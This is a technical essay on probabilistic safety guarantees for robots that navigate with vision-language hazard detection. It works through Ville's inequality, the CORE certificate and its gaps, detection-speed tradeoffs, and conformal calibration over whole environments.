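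A large $\epsilon$ keeps the robot out of gaps it could fit through. A margin of 0.3 metres on each side, for example, rules out any gap less than 0.6 metres wider than the robot. *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (van Dolderen, 2025) reduces this problem by using smaller margins where the robot has a good view and calculating the constants separately for each part of the map. In simulation, the resulting filter was up to 68.5% less conservative than the method of Dean and colleagues and still avoided collisions. However, when the robot gets stuck near a narrow gap, the system slows it down and ignores some of the highest sampled values of these constants. The worst-case proof applies only when the system ignores none of them.

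### Why a missed sign is a different kind of error

The tightened condition can handle a 0.3-metre error in the position of a sign the robot detects, but not a sign the robot fails to detect.

Suppose the robot is 0.5 metres from the edge of a wet floor but has missed the sign, so the nearest edge on its map is a wall 8 metres away. Even if the robot knows its position to the millimetre, and its state error is therefore practically zero, $h$ itself is wrong. The proof doesn't cover this mistake because it compares values of the *same* function $h$ at two nearby states. Covering it would take a 7.5-metre margin around every known obstacle, which would stop the robot in most buildings.

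Including the sign's position in the state doesn't help either. The robot would then have to estimate that position to within $\epsilon$, but it has no estimate for a sign it missed. Dean and colleagues also assume that each image determines the state uniquely, an assumption that fails if the sign is behind a pillar. Ravichandran and colleagues also distinguish failed detections from the state disturbances that measurement-robust barriers cover, and they use a probabilistic argument for failed detections.

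### Ville's inequality

That argument relies on a result named after Jean Ville, which also underlies many guarantees about random motion. Think of a gambler who plays unfavourable games and can't go into debt. The gambler starts with 1 euro, and whatever has happened so far, the expected amount after the next game is never more than the present amount. The gambler's wealth is then a nonnegative supermartingale. Ville's inequality limits the chance that it *ever* reaches a given level $\lambda$:

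$$\Pr\left[W_k\ge\lambda\ \text{for some } k\right]\le\frac{\mathbb E[W_0]}{\lambda}.$$

So the chance of ever having 10 euros is at most 10%, however long the gambler plays.

To prove the inequality, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $\lambda$, or after $N$ games if that hasn't happened. A stopping rule can't turn unfavourable games into favourable ones, so the expected final wealth is at most $\mathbb E[W_0]$. It is also at least $\lambda$ times the probability of reaching $\lambda$, because runs that reach $\lambda$ end with at least $\lambda$ and the others end with at least zero. Combining these bounds and dividing by $\lambda$ gives the inequality for $N$ games. Since the resulting bound doesn't depend on $N$, it also holds for unlimited play.

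The true chance can be much lower than the limit. In *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026) give the example of a player who starts with 1 euro and plays a single game. The player ends up with 4 euros with probability 0.1, 1 euro with probability 0.3 and nothing with probability 0.6. The chance of reaching 3 euros is 10%, but Ville's inequality only limits it to 33%. They show that the whole difference comes from three things: winners end up with more than the target, the game loses money on average, and some players who never reach the target still have money at the end.

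Both conditions are essential. If debt were allowed, losses in the other runs could offset the gains in the runs that reach $\lambda$, and the last step of the proof would fail.

The supermartingale condition is easier to overlook because it looks similar to a limit on the expected value at every step. Suppose that at each step, independently of the past, $W$ is 10 with probability 5% and otherwise 0. Its expected value is always 0.5, but its chance of reaching 10 is 64% within 20 steps and over 99% within 100. Ville's inequality would limit the chance of ever reaching 10 to at most 5%, but it doesn't apply because $W$ isn't a supermartingale. Whenever $W$ is 0, its expected next value is 0.5, which is higher.

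For processes that tend to rise, de la Peña and colleagues derive a limit that adds the expected rises before the crossing to the starting value. In this example, the rises over 20 steps total about 5.9, so the correct limit is $(0.5+5.9)/10$, or 64%.

Researchers make the same mistake in experiments when they check their data after every few subjects and stop as soon as the result looks significant. Each check may have a false-positive rate of only 5%, but under typical conditions they are certain to get a false positive eventually if they keep checking, as *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains. The distinction also matters for CORE, whose proof keeps an expected value below a limit at every moment and then applies Ville's inequality.

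### Leaving the safe set within K steps

Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, use Ville's inequality for robots whose motion is partly random, for instance because of uneven ground. The robot moves in discrete steps, and a random disturbance changes its state at each one. The filter has to keep the *expected* next value of $h$ at or above a fixed fraction $a$ of its present value:

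$$\mathbb E\left[h(x_{k+1})\mid x_k\right]\ge a\,h(x_k),\qquad 0<a<1.$$

They also assume that $h$ never exceeds some maximum $B$. A designer can arrange this, for example by treating all distances above 2 metres as 2 metres, as long as the expectation condition still holds for the new $h$.

A high $h$ is good for the robot, while Ville's inequality limits how high a process can rise. So the proof turns $h$ upside down and rescales it:

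$$W_k = B\,a^{-K}-a^{-k}\,h(x_k).$$

For the first $K$ steps, this process is never negative, because $h$ is at most $B$ and $a^{-k}$ is at most $a^{-K}$. It is also a supermartingale, since the factor $a^{-k}$ grows just fast enough to cancel the permitted fall in $h$. If the robot leaves the safe set, $h$ is negative and $W_k$ exceeds $B\,a^{-K}$. By Ville's inequality, the probability of this is at most $W_0$ divided by $B\,a^{-K}$, or

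$$\Pr[\text{exit within } K \text{ steps}]\le 1-\frac{h(x_0)}{B}\,a^K.$$

With CORE's filter setting and steps of 0.1 seconds, $h$ may fall by 2.5% per step, so $a=0.975$. The table compares this with a much more cautious filter that lets $h$ fall by 0.1% per step. In both cases, the robot starts at the maximum distance, $h(x_0)=B$.

| Steps $K$ | Time | Limit on exit risk, $a=0.975$ | Limit on exit risk, $a=0.999$ |
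|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2 s | 40% | 2% |
| 100 | 10 s | 92% | 10% |
| 600 | 1 min | over 99.9% | 45% |

The cautious filter guarantees about a 90% chance that the robot stays safe for ten seconds, but at 1 metre from an edge it may let the robot approach at an average of only 1 centimetre per second. A robot that starts closer to the edge gets a weaker guarantee.

If disturbances have no upper limit, a robot meant to stay within a bounded set will eventually leave it, so a useful safety guarantee has to specify a time period. For example, *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) describes a system in which a normally distributed disturbance causes a failure at least 30% of the time at every step, even with the best possible control. The probability that this system fails within five steps is about 85%.

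The rest of the weakening comes from the method. The bound depends only on the expected value of $h$ and ignores the size of the disturbances. Without disturbances, the robot would never leave the safe set, but the bound for 100 steps would still be 92%.

The 2024 paper therefore replaces Ville's inequality with Freedman's, which also uses the variance of $h$ and the most that $h$ can fall below its expected value in one step. Suppose the robot starts 2 metres from the edge with $a=0.975$, the standard deviation of $h$ per step is at most 5 millimetres, and the shortfall is at most 2 centimetres. The limit on the risk over 100 steps drops from 92% to about 2.5%. This version doesn't need a maximum for $h$, but someone has to establish the limits on the standard deviation and the shortfall.

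In the 2023 experiments, a simulated four-legged robot walked along a path 7 metres long and 1 metre wide. Over 50 trials with each of three controllers, the one designed for random disturbances left the path least often and by the smallest distance. The edges of the path were given in advance, so the bound didn't have to cover missed hazards. A guarantee against missed hazards needs a different process that depends on what the robot has not detected.

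### Whether anyone can prove safety in an open world

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, has objected that such a guarantee can't be given in general. Traditional safety engineering works from known hazards and the failure rates of components such as brakes. A robot that relies on perception must also estimate its own uncertainty, so that it can slow down or stop when that uncertainty is high. Dietterich considers this problem solved when the uncertainty comes from noise in familiar situations, but not when it comes from the robot's lack of knowledge. To detect something unfamiliar, the robot needs an internal representation that distinguishes it from what is familiar, and Dietterich believes that nobody can guarantee such a representation.

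Suppose a hospital uses a new kind of warning sign, and the robot's vision model represents it almost the same way as an ordinary poster. A novelty detector that relies on this representation would find nothing unusual about the sign. Dietterich concludes that safety in an open world cannot be proven, because a proof would require perfect knowledge of the gaps in the robot's models.

The argument is strong against any claim that a robot will be safe in *every* environment, or that it will always recognise when it can't handle one, but weaker against a claim about how often it will be safe. Even if a robot can't recognise its own mistakes, its makers can show that it is safe in 90% of buildings by testing it in a random sample and counting the failures, including those caused by signs nobody had anticipated. But they have to assume that future buildings resemble the sample, and the robot can't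 verify this from inside a new one.

In a reply to Dietterich, one defender of proofs about self-driving cars agrees that nobody can prove open-world safety in general but argues that narrower proofs are still worth having. A proof can rule out certain technical flaws in a program, even though it doesn't stop a criminal from tricking an employee into revealing a password. Dietterich similarly suggests that researchers describe such results as provable safety given certain assumptions, state those assumptions explicitly, and measure progress by how far they can reduce them.

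If a proof limits the risk to $\delta$ when its assumptions hold, and the assumptions fail with probability $\eta$, the total risk is at most $\delta+\eta$. With $\delta=10\%$ and $\eta=20\%$, a "90% guarantee" only ensures that the robot is safe with probability at least 70%. The proof doesn't supply $\eta$, so a bystander can't work out from the 90% alone how likely the robot is to be safe.

How much this matters depends on whether anyone can check the assumptions. Engineers can measure a robot's braking distance and position error before it enters a building, and the software can detect during a run that its optimisation has no solution. It is much harder to check that the robot detects hazards at the assumed rate. Ravichandran and colleagues make their 90% guarantee conditional on having calibrated this rate safely. Tests can support the assumption for familiar kinds of hazard, but the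 robot can't register during a run that it has missed a hazard, because it would have to detect the hazard to do so. For perception, then, a conditional guarantee turns Dietterich's problem into an assumption without solving it, though people can at least look for evidence against that assumption. Dietterich also recommends monitoring systems after deployment, investigating near misses and changing the design accordingly, and warns that budget cuts and staff turnover often erode this work.

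## A bound built on the chance of detecting a hazard

A robot approaching a wet-floor sign takes several images of it, and each image gives the VLM another chance to recognise the sign. Driving more slowly gives it more chances. Ravichandran and colleagues base CORE's guarantee on this. By their Theorem 1, if the robot looks often enough for its speed, the chance that it ever enters an unsafe region is at most $\delta$.

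### The premises

The theorem assumes a detection function $m(r)$, a lower bound on the probability that one new image reveals an unsafe region at distance $r$. The function must be zero beyond some maximum range $D$, lie strictly between 0 and 1 within that range, and decrease with distance. These conditions are not very restrictive, because a designer can replace a function that violates them with a lower one that satisfies them, and the lower function is still a valid lower bound.

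In some contexts, such as a building full of warning signs the VLM never learned to recognize, it may miss hazards no matter how many observations it receives. The theorem allots a share $\gamma$ of contexts to these cases and treats them all as failures, which leaves a risk of $\delta-\gamma$ for the contexts in which the detection function holds.

The robot must also start with no undetected hazard closer than an initial safe radius $R$, which is 4 metres in the experiments.

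Now write $r$ for the distance from the robot to the nearest hazard it has not detected. The robot can't measure this distance, so the theorem deals with the expected value of an inverse distance, $c/(r+\ell)$, where $c$ and $\ell$ are positive constants that the designer chooses. This quantity grows as the robot nears the hazard and reaches $c/\ell$ when the robot enters it. At each time, the robot must gather enough observations to ensure that

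$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{c}{r+\ell}\right]\le\frac{c\,(\delta-\gamma)}{\ell}.$$

The constant $c$ appears on both sides and cancels. Dividing by $c/\ell$ leaves a simpler quantity, which we can call the danger score:

$$w=\frac{\ell}{r+\ell},\qquad \mathbb E[w]\le\delta-\gamma.$$

With $\ell=0.1$ metres, the score is 0.024 when the nearest undetected hazard is 4 metres away, 0.1 at 0.9 metres, and 1 inside the hazard.

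### The proof, step by step

The proof begins with the safe start. If no undetected hazard is closer than 4 metres, the score is at most 0.024, regardless of what the robot has looked at.

Next, it shows that further observations from the same position never raise the expected score. Suppose an undetected hazard is either 0.5 or 3.5 metres away, with equal probability. The VLM would detect it from one image 90% of the time at the shorter distance and 50% at the longer one. If the VLM detects nothing, the hazard is probably at the longer distance, because the VLM would probably have detected it at the shorter one. The chance that the hazard is near drops from one half to one sixth, and the expected score falls from 0.097 to 0.051. For the general case, Ravichandran and colleagues differentiate the expected score with respect to the number of observations. The derivative is the covariance of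 two functions of distance, one falling and one rising, so it can't be positive.

The proof then applies Ville's inequality to the score. A score of 1 means the robot has entered a hazard. If the score is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at or below $\delta-\gamma$, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most $\delta-\gamma$.

Finally, it adds back the share $\gamma$ of contexts in which the detection function may be wrong, which brings the total risk to at most $\delta$. The analysis treats the map as fixed while the safety filter runs, because the filter is about a hundred times faster than the VLM.

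Further observations that reveal no hazard don't change the expected score if the VLM's detection rate is the same at every distance. In the example, if the VLM detects 75% of hazards at both distances, each such image leaves the odds at one half and the expected score at 0.097. These images make undetected hazards rarer, but the formula applies only to the case where an undetected hazard exists and measures only its distance, so the detection rate cancels out.

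The detection function in CORE's certificate is almost exactly of this kind: $m(r)=0.75-\epsilon r/D$, where the small $\epsilon$ satisfies the condition that $m$ falls with distance. So the certificate can't rest on this bound in practice. The bound would also require the robot to stop, take a fixed number of images, move and stop again, which the researchers call unnatural motion. They instead use an inequality that turns the detection function into a maximum speed.

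### Rebuilding the 90% certificate

That inequality considers a worst case in which a hazard lies at distance $D$ and the robot drives straight at it at full speed. The robot gets $k$ looks at equal intervals along the way. It either detects the hazard at one of them or misses it every time and drives in. With $c$ cancelled, the condition is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\frac{\ell}{\ell+r_i}\,P_i+P_{\text{miss}}\le\delta-\gamma,\qquad r_i=D\,\frac{k-i}{k}.$$

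Here $P_i$ is the probability that the first detection happens at distance $r_i$, and $P_{\text{miss}}$ is the probability that every look fails.

Ravichandran and colleagues take $D$ to be 4 metres. At 0.35 metres per second, the robot covers this distance in 11.4 seconds. They assume about 3 seconds per answer, which allows three complete looks. They lower the detection rate from the measured 85% to 75%, set $\gamma=0$, and find that $c=1$ and $\ell=0.1$ satisfy the condition for $\delta=0.1$. They conclude that the robot will traverse 90% of trajectories safely if the detection rate is right.

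The paper gives these settings without the resulting risk, but anyone can put them into the inequality. The three looks take place 4, 2.67 and 1.33 metres from the hazard. If successive looks are independent, the terms are

$$0.0068+0.0033+0.0156\approx 0.026.$$

The bound is therefore 2.6%, well below the permitted 10%. Most of it is $0.25^3$, the probability of three misses. The other two terms come from detections at short range and shrink towards zero as $\ell$ does, so the inverse distance contributes very little to the bound.

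The table repeats the calculation for one and two looks. It also covers a stricter reading of the theorem, under which the look from exactly 4 metres reveals nothing because the detection function is zero at distance $D$ and beyond.

| Looks | Longest time per answer | Bound if the look at 4 m counts | Bound if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 s | 25% | 100% |
| 2 | 5.7 s | 7.1% | 28.6% |
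| 3 | 3.8 s | 2.6% | 10.3% |

On the stricter reading, the bound for three looks is slightly above the 10% target. Reducing $\ell$ from 0.1 to 0.09 lowers it to 9.9%. With two looks, the bound is at least 25% for any $\ell$.

The number of looks matters because 3 seconds per answer is shorter than the measured times. Gemma 3 27B took 4.1 seconds per answer in the model comparison and averaged 4.37 seconds in the complete system. Only removing the written justification from its answers brought the time close to 3 seconds, and that made the model less accurate. At 4.37 seconds per answer, the robot has time for 2.6 looks. The certificate still holds, at 7.1%, if the partial look counts, but fails if only the two complete looks count. Slowing the robot to 0.30 metres per second would restore the third look.

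### The 75% and the share set aside

The reduction from 85% to 75% is a reasonable allowance for having only 100 test images. If the true rate were 75%, the VLM would score 85% or better only about 1% of the time. But the main text of the CORE paper gives another reason to choose a cautious detection function, which is that a hazard the VLM misses in one image is likely to be hard to detect in the next. The appendix derives the 75% entirely from the limited number of images, so the figure includes no allowance for repeated misses.

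The test also produced only a single average, while the theorem needs a lower bound at every distance. VLMs may well do worse on distant signs. CORE's prompt also tells the VLM to list only what matters for immediate navigation and to leave out the "distant horizon", so the VLM might recognise a sign 7 metres away but not report it.

The main text and the appendix also use different values for $\gamma$. In the main text, the researchers set it to a third of the total risk, or 3.3%, which would leave 6.7% for the rest. In the appendix, they set it to zero, which would leave the full 10%, and acknowledge that assuming the same detection rate in every context is not conservative. The bound for three looks is low enough with either value. With two looks and $\ell=0.1$, the bound is 7.1%, which is low enough only if $\gamma$ is zero.

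Neither version includes a measurement of $\gamma$, but the researchers give a fallback for the worst case. If the VLM always fails in 25% of contexts and works perfectly in the others, then $\delta=\gamma=0.25$ and the guarantee drops to 75% safe traversal. Looking more often or driving more slowly doesn't improve this figure.

Real misses probably fall somewhere between independent and completely repeated, and we can work out how much repetition is compatible with the 90% figure. Suppose the VLM misses a hazard 25% of the time on the first look, and after each miss it misses again with probability $q$. The chance of three misses in a row is $0.25q^2$, which is at most 10% if $q$ is at most 63%. With two looks, $q$ can be at most 40%. In the earlier example in which one hazard in five was hard to detect, the chance of a second miss was 67%, just over the limit even for three looks.

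We can also express the tolerance as a share of hazards that the VLM never detects. If its misses on the remaining hazards are independent from one look to the next, and the overall miss rate stays at 25%, three looks keep the risk within 10% only if the VLM never detects fewer than about 9.5% of hazards. The guarantee would therefore fail if roughly two in five of the VLM's misses were on hazards it never detects. This share can't be determined from the 100 test images, but a modest experiment could measure it by photographing each hazard several times along a realistic approach.

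### Whether the score is a supermartingale

Ville's inequality applies only if the expected next score never exceeds the current one. The proof in the CORE paper instead keeps the expected score below $\delta-\gamma$ at each time. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* points out that such a limit supports only Markov's inequality, which bounds the chance of a high score at one fixed time.

We can check the stronger condition for a single hazard using the certificate's settings. If the VLM detects the hazard, the score drops to zero because no undetected hazard remains. If the VLM misses it, the robot drives on to the position where it looks next.

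| Distance to the undetected hazard | Present score | Expected next score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| 2.67 m | 0.036 | 0.017 |
| 1.33 m | 0.070 | 0.25 |

The condition holds for the first two looks but fails for the last. At 1.33 metres, the robot has one look left and a 25% chance of driving into the hazard, but its score is only 0.070. Choosing $\ell=4/9$ metres would fix this, because the score would then start at exactly 0.1, reach 0.25 at 1.33 metres, and never be expected to rise at the next look. For a single hazard, though, we don't need Ville's inequality, because the chance of entering it is the chance of three misses, which is about 1.6% if the looks are independent.

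In a footnote, Ravichandran and colleagues write that they don't necessarily guarantee the condition when the inverse distance is below its limit, although they say the controllers from their optimisation satisfy it. Other controllers could let the expected value rise from a very low level. In that case, they write, the score becomes an e-process, to which Ville's inequality also applies.

The last part is true of e-processes, but the footnote doesn't show that the score is one. *Betting on Bets* (2026) defines an e-process as a nonnegative process whose expected value is at most 1 at *every* stopping time. A stopping time is a rule for when to stop that uses only what has happened so far, such as stopping when the robot enters a hazard. For a 10% guarantee, we multiply the danger score by 10, so that entering a hazard gives a value of 10. If the robot ever enters a hazard with probability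 $p$, the expected value under this rule is at least $10p$, which is at most 1 only if $p$ is at most 10%. Proving that the score is an e-process would therefore require already having proved that the risk is at most 10%.

### One hazard after another

The gap in the proof matters when the robot meets several hazards in one run. After it has dealt with a wet-floor sign, there may be no undetected hazard nearby, and its score is close to zero. When the next sign comes into range, the expected score rises again, which can't happen with a supermartingale. Each rise adds to the total risk.

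Suppose every hazard on the robot's path gets three independent looks at a detection rate of 75%. The chance that the robot completely misses at least one of $n$ hazards is

$$1-(1-0.25^3)^n.$$

The risk is 9.0% for six hazards and 10.4% for seven, which exceeds the robot's 10% limit. For 20 hazards it is 27%. The measured response time allows only two looks per hazard, and with two looks, the risk is 12% for only two hazards.

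Yet the theorem bounds the chance of *ever* entering an unsafe region, however long the robot runs and however many hazards it meets. No such bound can hold for an endless series of hazards if each carries the same independent chance of a complete miss, because the robot would eventually miss one. Random motion creates a similar problem, which Cosner and colleagues avoid by bounding the risk only for a stated number of steps. CORE's certificate is similarly best read as a guarantee for a run with one hazard, or at most a few, on the robot's path.

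The same problem arises in motion planning. *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (2017) shows that a robot can always be following a plan with an acceptable risk and still exceed that risk over its lifetime. This happens when the robot survives the first part of a plan, then switches to a new plan that is acceptable by itself, without counting the risk it has already taken. The paper's solution is to set a limit on lifetime risk and subtract each risk from it just before the robot takes that risk.

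CORE could use such a budget too. If the designers expect at most 20 hazards per run, each may have about a 0.5% chance of being missed on every look. Four looks, each with a 75% chance of detecting the hazard, reduce that chance to 0.4%, which gives a 7.5% chance of missing at least one of 20 hazards. At 4.37 seconds per answer, the robot would have to slow to 0.23 metres per second to get four looks over 4 metres. That speed is tolerable, but the four looks provide the stated protection only if the misses are independent.

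### One detection or a majority

The theorem assumes that a hazard is handled once the VLM detects it in a single image, but CORE's map marks a cell as off-limits only if the cell has more unsafe points than safe ones.

Suppose three looks contribute equally many points and each detects the hazard with probability 75%. The hazard stays unmarked if at most one look detects it:

$$0.25^3+3\times0.75\times0.25^2\approx 15.6\%.$$

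This is ten times the 1.6% that the certificate relies on and exceeds the 10% limit for a single hazard. With two equal looks, both have to succeed, so the hazard stays unmarked about 44% of the time. That is worse than the 25% for one look, even though the robot has more information.

In reality, closer looks count for more, because the number of points in a cell falls with roughly the cube of the distance. At full speed and 4.37 seconds per answer, the robot might look at a sign from 7.0, 5.5 and 3.9 metres. If the first image adds 10 points to a cell, the second adds about 21 and the third about 56, more than the other two together. If the software applies each answer to only one image, the answer for the last image alone determines whether the hazard is marked, and the hazard stays unmarked 25% of the time.

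An early detection doesn't help in such a case, because the robot hasn't yet acted on it. The filter intervenes only when the robot is within 1.4 metres of an unsafe region. By then, the system has stopped adding points for that region, since it discards everything closer than 3 metres, so the majority at 3 metres stays on the map as the robot arrives.

Designers could make the map match the theorem by closing a cell after any single detection and keeping it closed. The robot would then stop for more phantom hazards and would need a way to reopen cells after false alarms. Designers could also keep the majority rule and calculate the guarantee for that rule. With three equal looks and a 75% chance of detection per look, the guarantee would be about 84% for one hazard.

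The 3-metre cut-off also conflicts with the certificate, which is based on looks at 4, 2.67 and 1.33 metres. The last two are too close for the system to use, so only the look at 4 metres would add to the map. That leaves a 25% chance of missing the hazard.

The usable range runs from 7 metres to 3, which is again 4 metres of travel. Moving the three looks out to 7, 5.67 and 4.33 metres changes neither the number of looks nor the chance of missing the hazard every time. The calculation therefore still holds with the cut-off when a hazard comes into view at least 7 metres away. It doesn't hold when the initial safe radius is only 4 metres. A robot that sets off towards an undetected sign 4 metres ahead has 1 metre of useful travel, or 2.9 seconds, before the sign is too close to map. That is too short for one complete answer at the measured speed. The same applies to a sign that first becomes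 visible around a corner. In both situations, the robot would have to wait for several answers before moving, as in the version of the method with stops.

### Speed, delay and risk

For a single hazard and independent looks, the useful core of the theorem is a simple relation. If the robot has a distance $L$ in which to detect a hazard, drives at speed $v$, needs $\tau$ seconds per answer and detects the hazard with probability $p$ each time, then

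$$\text{risk}\approx(1-p)^n,\qquad n=\left\lfloor\frac{L}{v\tau}\right\rfloor.$$

The brackets round the number of looks down, because an unfinished answer doesn't help.

Search theorists have long used this idea, which they call the glimpse model, to calculate how likely a patrol or a sensor is to detect a moving target. *Underwater Barrier Sensing Under a Network False-Alarm Budget* (2026) applies it to underwater sensors as a detection rate per metre, $-\ln(1-p)/(v\tau)$. At CORE's top speed $v$, with a 75% chance of detection per look ($p$) and 4.37 seconds per answer ($\tau$), the rate is about 0.91 per metre. To limit the chance of missing the hazard to 10%, the rate multiplied by the distance travelled must reach $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, which takes about 2.5 metres if we allow fractions of a look. The paper notes that successive looks may be correlated, but assumes independence to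 keep the calculation manageable.

*How Does Perception Affect Safety* (Zhang, Chong and Youcef-Toumi, 2023) derives the same formula for robot arms that work next to people. It first subtracts from $L$ the distance the arm covers while reacting and the possible error in the detected position of a person's hand. The same correction would matter for CORE. Its VLM and grounding step together take 5.1 seconds, in which the robot covers 1.8 metres, so two complete updates use nearly 3.6 of the 4 metres. If position errors or a late start took away another half metre, the robot would have room for only one update, and the risk would rise from about 6% to 25%. The paper also proposes a faster detector that processes only the relevant part of each image. This detector cut processing time by up to 30% and, according to the formula, lowered the collision probability in dangerous situations by 11%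 for one baseline model.

Because the risk depends on both $p$ and $\tau$, a less accurate model can be safer if it is fast enough. *EdgeFlowNet* (Raju, Singh and colleagues, 2024) calculates the theoretical top speed of a small drone that detects obstacles up to 3.5 metres away. That speed is about 9 metres per second with a slower detector that finds about 90% of obstacles, and about 16 metres per second with the paper's own detector, which finds only about 70% but processes images far more often.

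Ravichandran and colleagues leave open whether a smaller, faster VLM would suit CORE better, and the relation also gives a conditional answer to that question. The table uses the accuracy and response times from their tests and assumes 4 metres of travel at 0.35 metres per second. The last two columns give the chance that the VLM misses a hazard every time, first if misses are independent and then if they always repeat.

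| Model | Unsafe predicates correct | Time per answer | Looks | Independent misses | Repeated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 67% | 2.2 s | 5 | 0.4% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 4.1 s | 2 | 2.3% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 27B without written justification | 77% | 2.8 s | 4 | 0.3% | 23% |
| Llava 34B | 56% | 6.0 s | 1 | 44% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 73% | 26.6 s | 0 | 100% | 100% |

If misses are independent, the smaller Gemma model is about six times as safe as the model in CORE, and the larger model without the written justification is safer still. If misses repeat, the order reverses, and the slow, accurate version in CORE is the safest of the three. The best choice therefore depends on how often misses repeat, which the researchers did not measure. This comparison ignores false alarms, and the version without a justification would often fail to recognise safe floor.

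The formula's assumption that misses are independent becomes unrealistic for very fast models. AlphaAdj's VLM answers in 0.158 seconds, while Chen and Chandra report 1.75 and 9.07 seconds for two earlier navigation systems. Over the same 4 metres, these times allow 72 looks, six looks and one look. At a detection rate of 75%, the formula gives a chance of less than one in $10^{43}$ that all 72 looks miss the hazard. This figure is not credible, because the images would be about 6 centimetres apart and nearly identical. Extra looks reduce the risk from misses that vary between images, but a hazard that the VLM can't recognise stays undetected at any speed, so the total risk never falls below $\gamma$.

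## Guarantees calibrated on a sample of environments

The detection rate in CORE's certificate applies to a single look, so a guarantee for a whole run needs a further assumption about how often misses repeat. Conformal prediction can avoid that assumption by treating a whole environment as one case. A team tests the robot's perception in a sample of environments with known correct answers, records the worst error in each, and chooses a safety margin that would have been large enough in most of them. If the next environment comes from the same population, the margin will probably be large enough there too.

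### A threshold from 400 rooms

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) calibrated an object detector in 400 simulated rooms containing chairs. The detector draws boxes around the chairs, and the boxes are often slightly wrong. Each room gets one error score, which is the distance in metres by which the software would have to enlarge the boxes to cover every chair completely.

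Suppose the margin should be large enough in 85% of new rooms. We sort the 400 scores from smallest to largest and use as the threshold the score in place

$$p=\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil=\lceil 401\times 0.85\rceil=341.$$

This follows from ranking the new room's unknown score with the 400 known ones. If the 401 rooms are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 401 ranks. It is no larger than the 341st-lowest calibration score if it ranks among the lowest 341, which has probability 341/401, or 85.04%. Using the 340th score would give 84.8%, just short of the target.

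This argument does not depend on how the detector works or how its errors are distributed. A poor detector leads to a large threshold, which may leave the robot no room to move, but the 85% guarantee still holds.

The 85% is an average over both the new room and the choice of calibration rooms. A team has only one set of 400 calibration rooms, which may happen to be easy. With the 341st score as the threshold, about 48% of possible calibration sets give a margin that is large enough in fewer than 85% of new rooms. The shortfall is usually one or two percentage points.

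To guard against an unlucky calibration set, Dixit and colleagues require 99% confidence that the set they used covers at least 85% of new rooms. About 340 of the 400 scores should fall below the true 85th percentile, and the chance that 357 or more do is just under 1%. So they need roughly the 357th score instead of the 341st, which covers 89% of new rooms on average. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this stricter guarantee assumes the scores are independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

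### Why the unit is a whole environment

Single images are easier to collect than environments, since one room can supply thousands, but calibrating on them can fail because the robot's planner affects which images the robot gets. Suppose a detector is accurate when it views a chair from the front and poor from the side. The robot drives straight towards its goal and mostly gets front views, so a team calibrates on those and adds a matching margin to the detector's boxes. The larger boxes block the direct route, so the robot goes around and gets side views, for which the margin is too small.

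Dixit and colleagues call this closed-loop distribution shift. Their solution is to score each room by its worst error over 2,000 sampled robot positions:

$$U_i=\min\{\,q : A_i\subseteq B_{s,i}+q\ \text{ for every sampled position } s\,\}.$$

Here $A_i$ is the space the chairs occupy in room $i$, $B_{s,i}$ is the space inside the boxes the detector draws from position $s$, and $+q$ means enlarging every box by $q$ on each side. A margin large enough for the worst position is large enough for any route through these positions, so changing the planner doesn't invalidate it. The score counts only chairs in view. The planner handles the rest by keeping the robot out of space it has not yet observed.

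Single steps are also poor calibration cases because steps within one run depend on each other. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) tested this on AI models that follow written route instructions through buildings. Its method gives the robot a set of possible next actions that should include the correct one. For the model DUET, with a 90% target, calibrating on pooled steps produced sets that included the correct action at 85.4% of steps. Calibrating on the worst step of each route raised this to 96.5%, but the average set grew from 2.6 actions to 6.7. The test buildings differed from the calibration buildings, so pooling may not explain the whole shortfall.

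Another option is to divide the tolerated risk among the steps, as Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) do in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* for a robot that predicts where pedestrians will walk. A 10% risk over 20 steps leaves 0.5% per step, and a finite threshold then requires at least 199 recorded trajectories. Calibrating on only the largest error from each trajectory would require at least nine. Their guarantee covers moving people, which the method of Dixit and colleagues does not, but it assumes that the robot's movements don't change how people walk.

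### Enlarged boxes in simulated and real rooms

For an 85% target, calibration gave a margin of 0.73 metres on each side of every box (the paper's appendix gives 0.75 for the simulations). This is large for a room 8 metres square, because it shrinks a 1.8-metre gap between two chairs to about a third of a metre.

The robot regains free space by combining its views. It treats a spot as occupied only if the enlarged boxes from every view so far cover it. If the margin is large enough for the room, each view's boxes contain all the visible chairs, so their overlap does too. But if the margin is too small for the room, one bad view can permanently clear a spot where a chair stands. CORE's map, which counts points, can recover from such an error if later views outweigh it.

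Dixit and colleagues compared their method with a baseline that also uses conformal prediction but averages the error over positions instead of taking the worst. In 100 new simulated rooms, their robot never hit a chair and never mistook one for free space. The baseline robot mistook a chair for free space in 54% of rooms and collided in 14%. After a change to one planner setting, it made that mistake in 64% of rooms but collided in only 2%, so its collision rate depended heavily on the planner. With the same change, Dixit and colleagues' robot mistook a chair for free space in 2% of rooms and still never collided. Their robot reached its goal slightly less often than the robots it was compared with.

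The researchers then used the margin from simulation on a four-legged robot in 30 physical layouts. The robot stayed safe in 90% of them, above the target of 85%. With the baseline's margin of only 0.02 metres, the robot misdetected free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them.

The 90% rate is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't strictly apply to these trials. The calibration rooms had one to five chairs and the physical layouts had four to eight, which makes a large worst error more likely. The real camera images may also differ from the simulated ones. Thirty trials are too few to establish that the true rate is above 85%.

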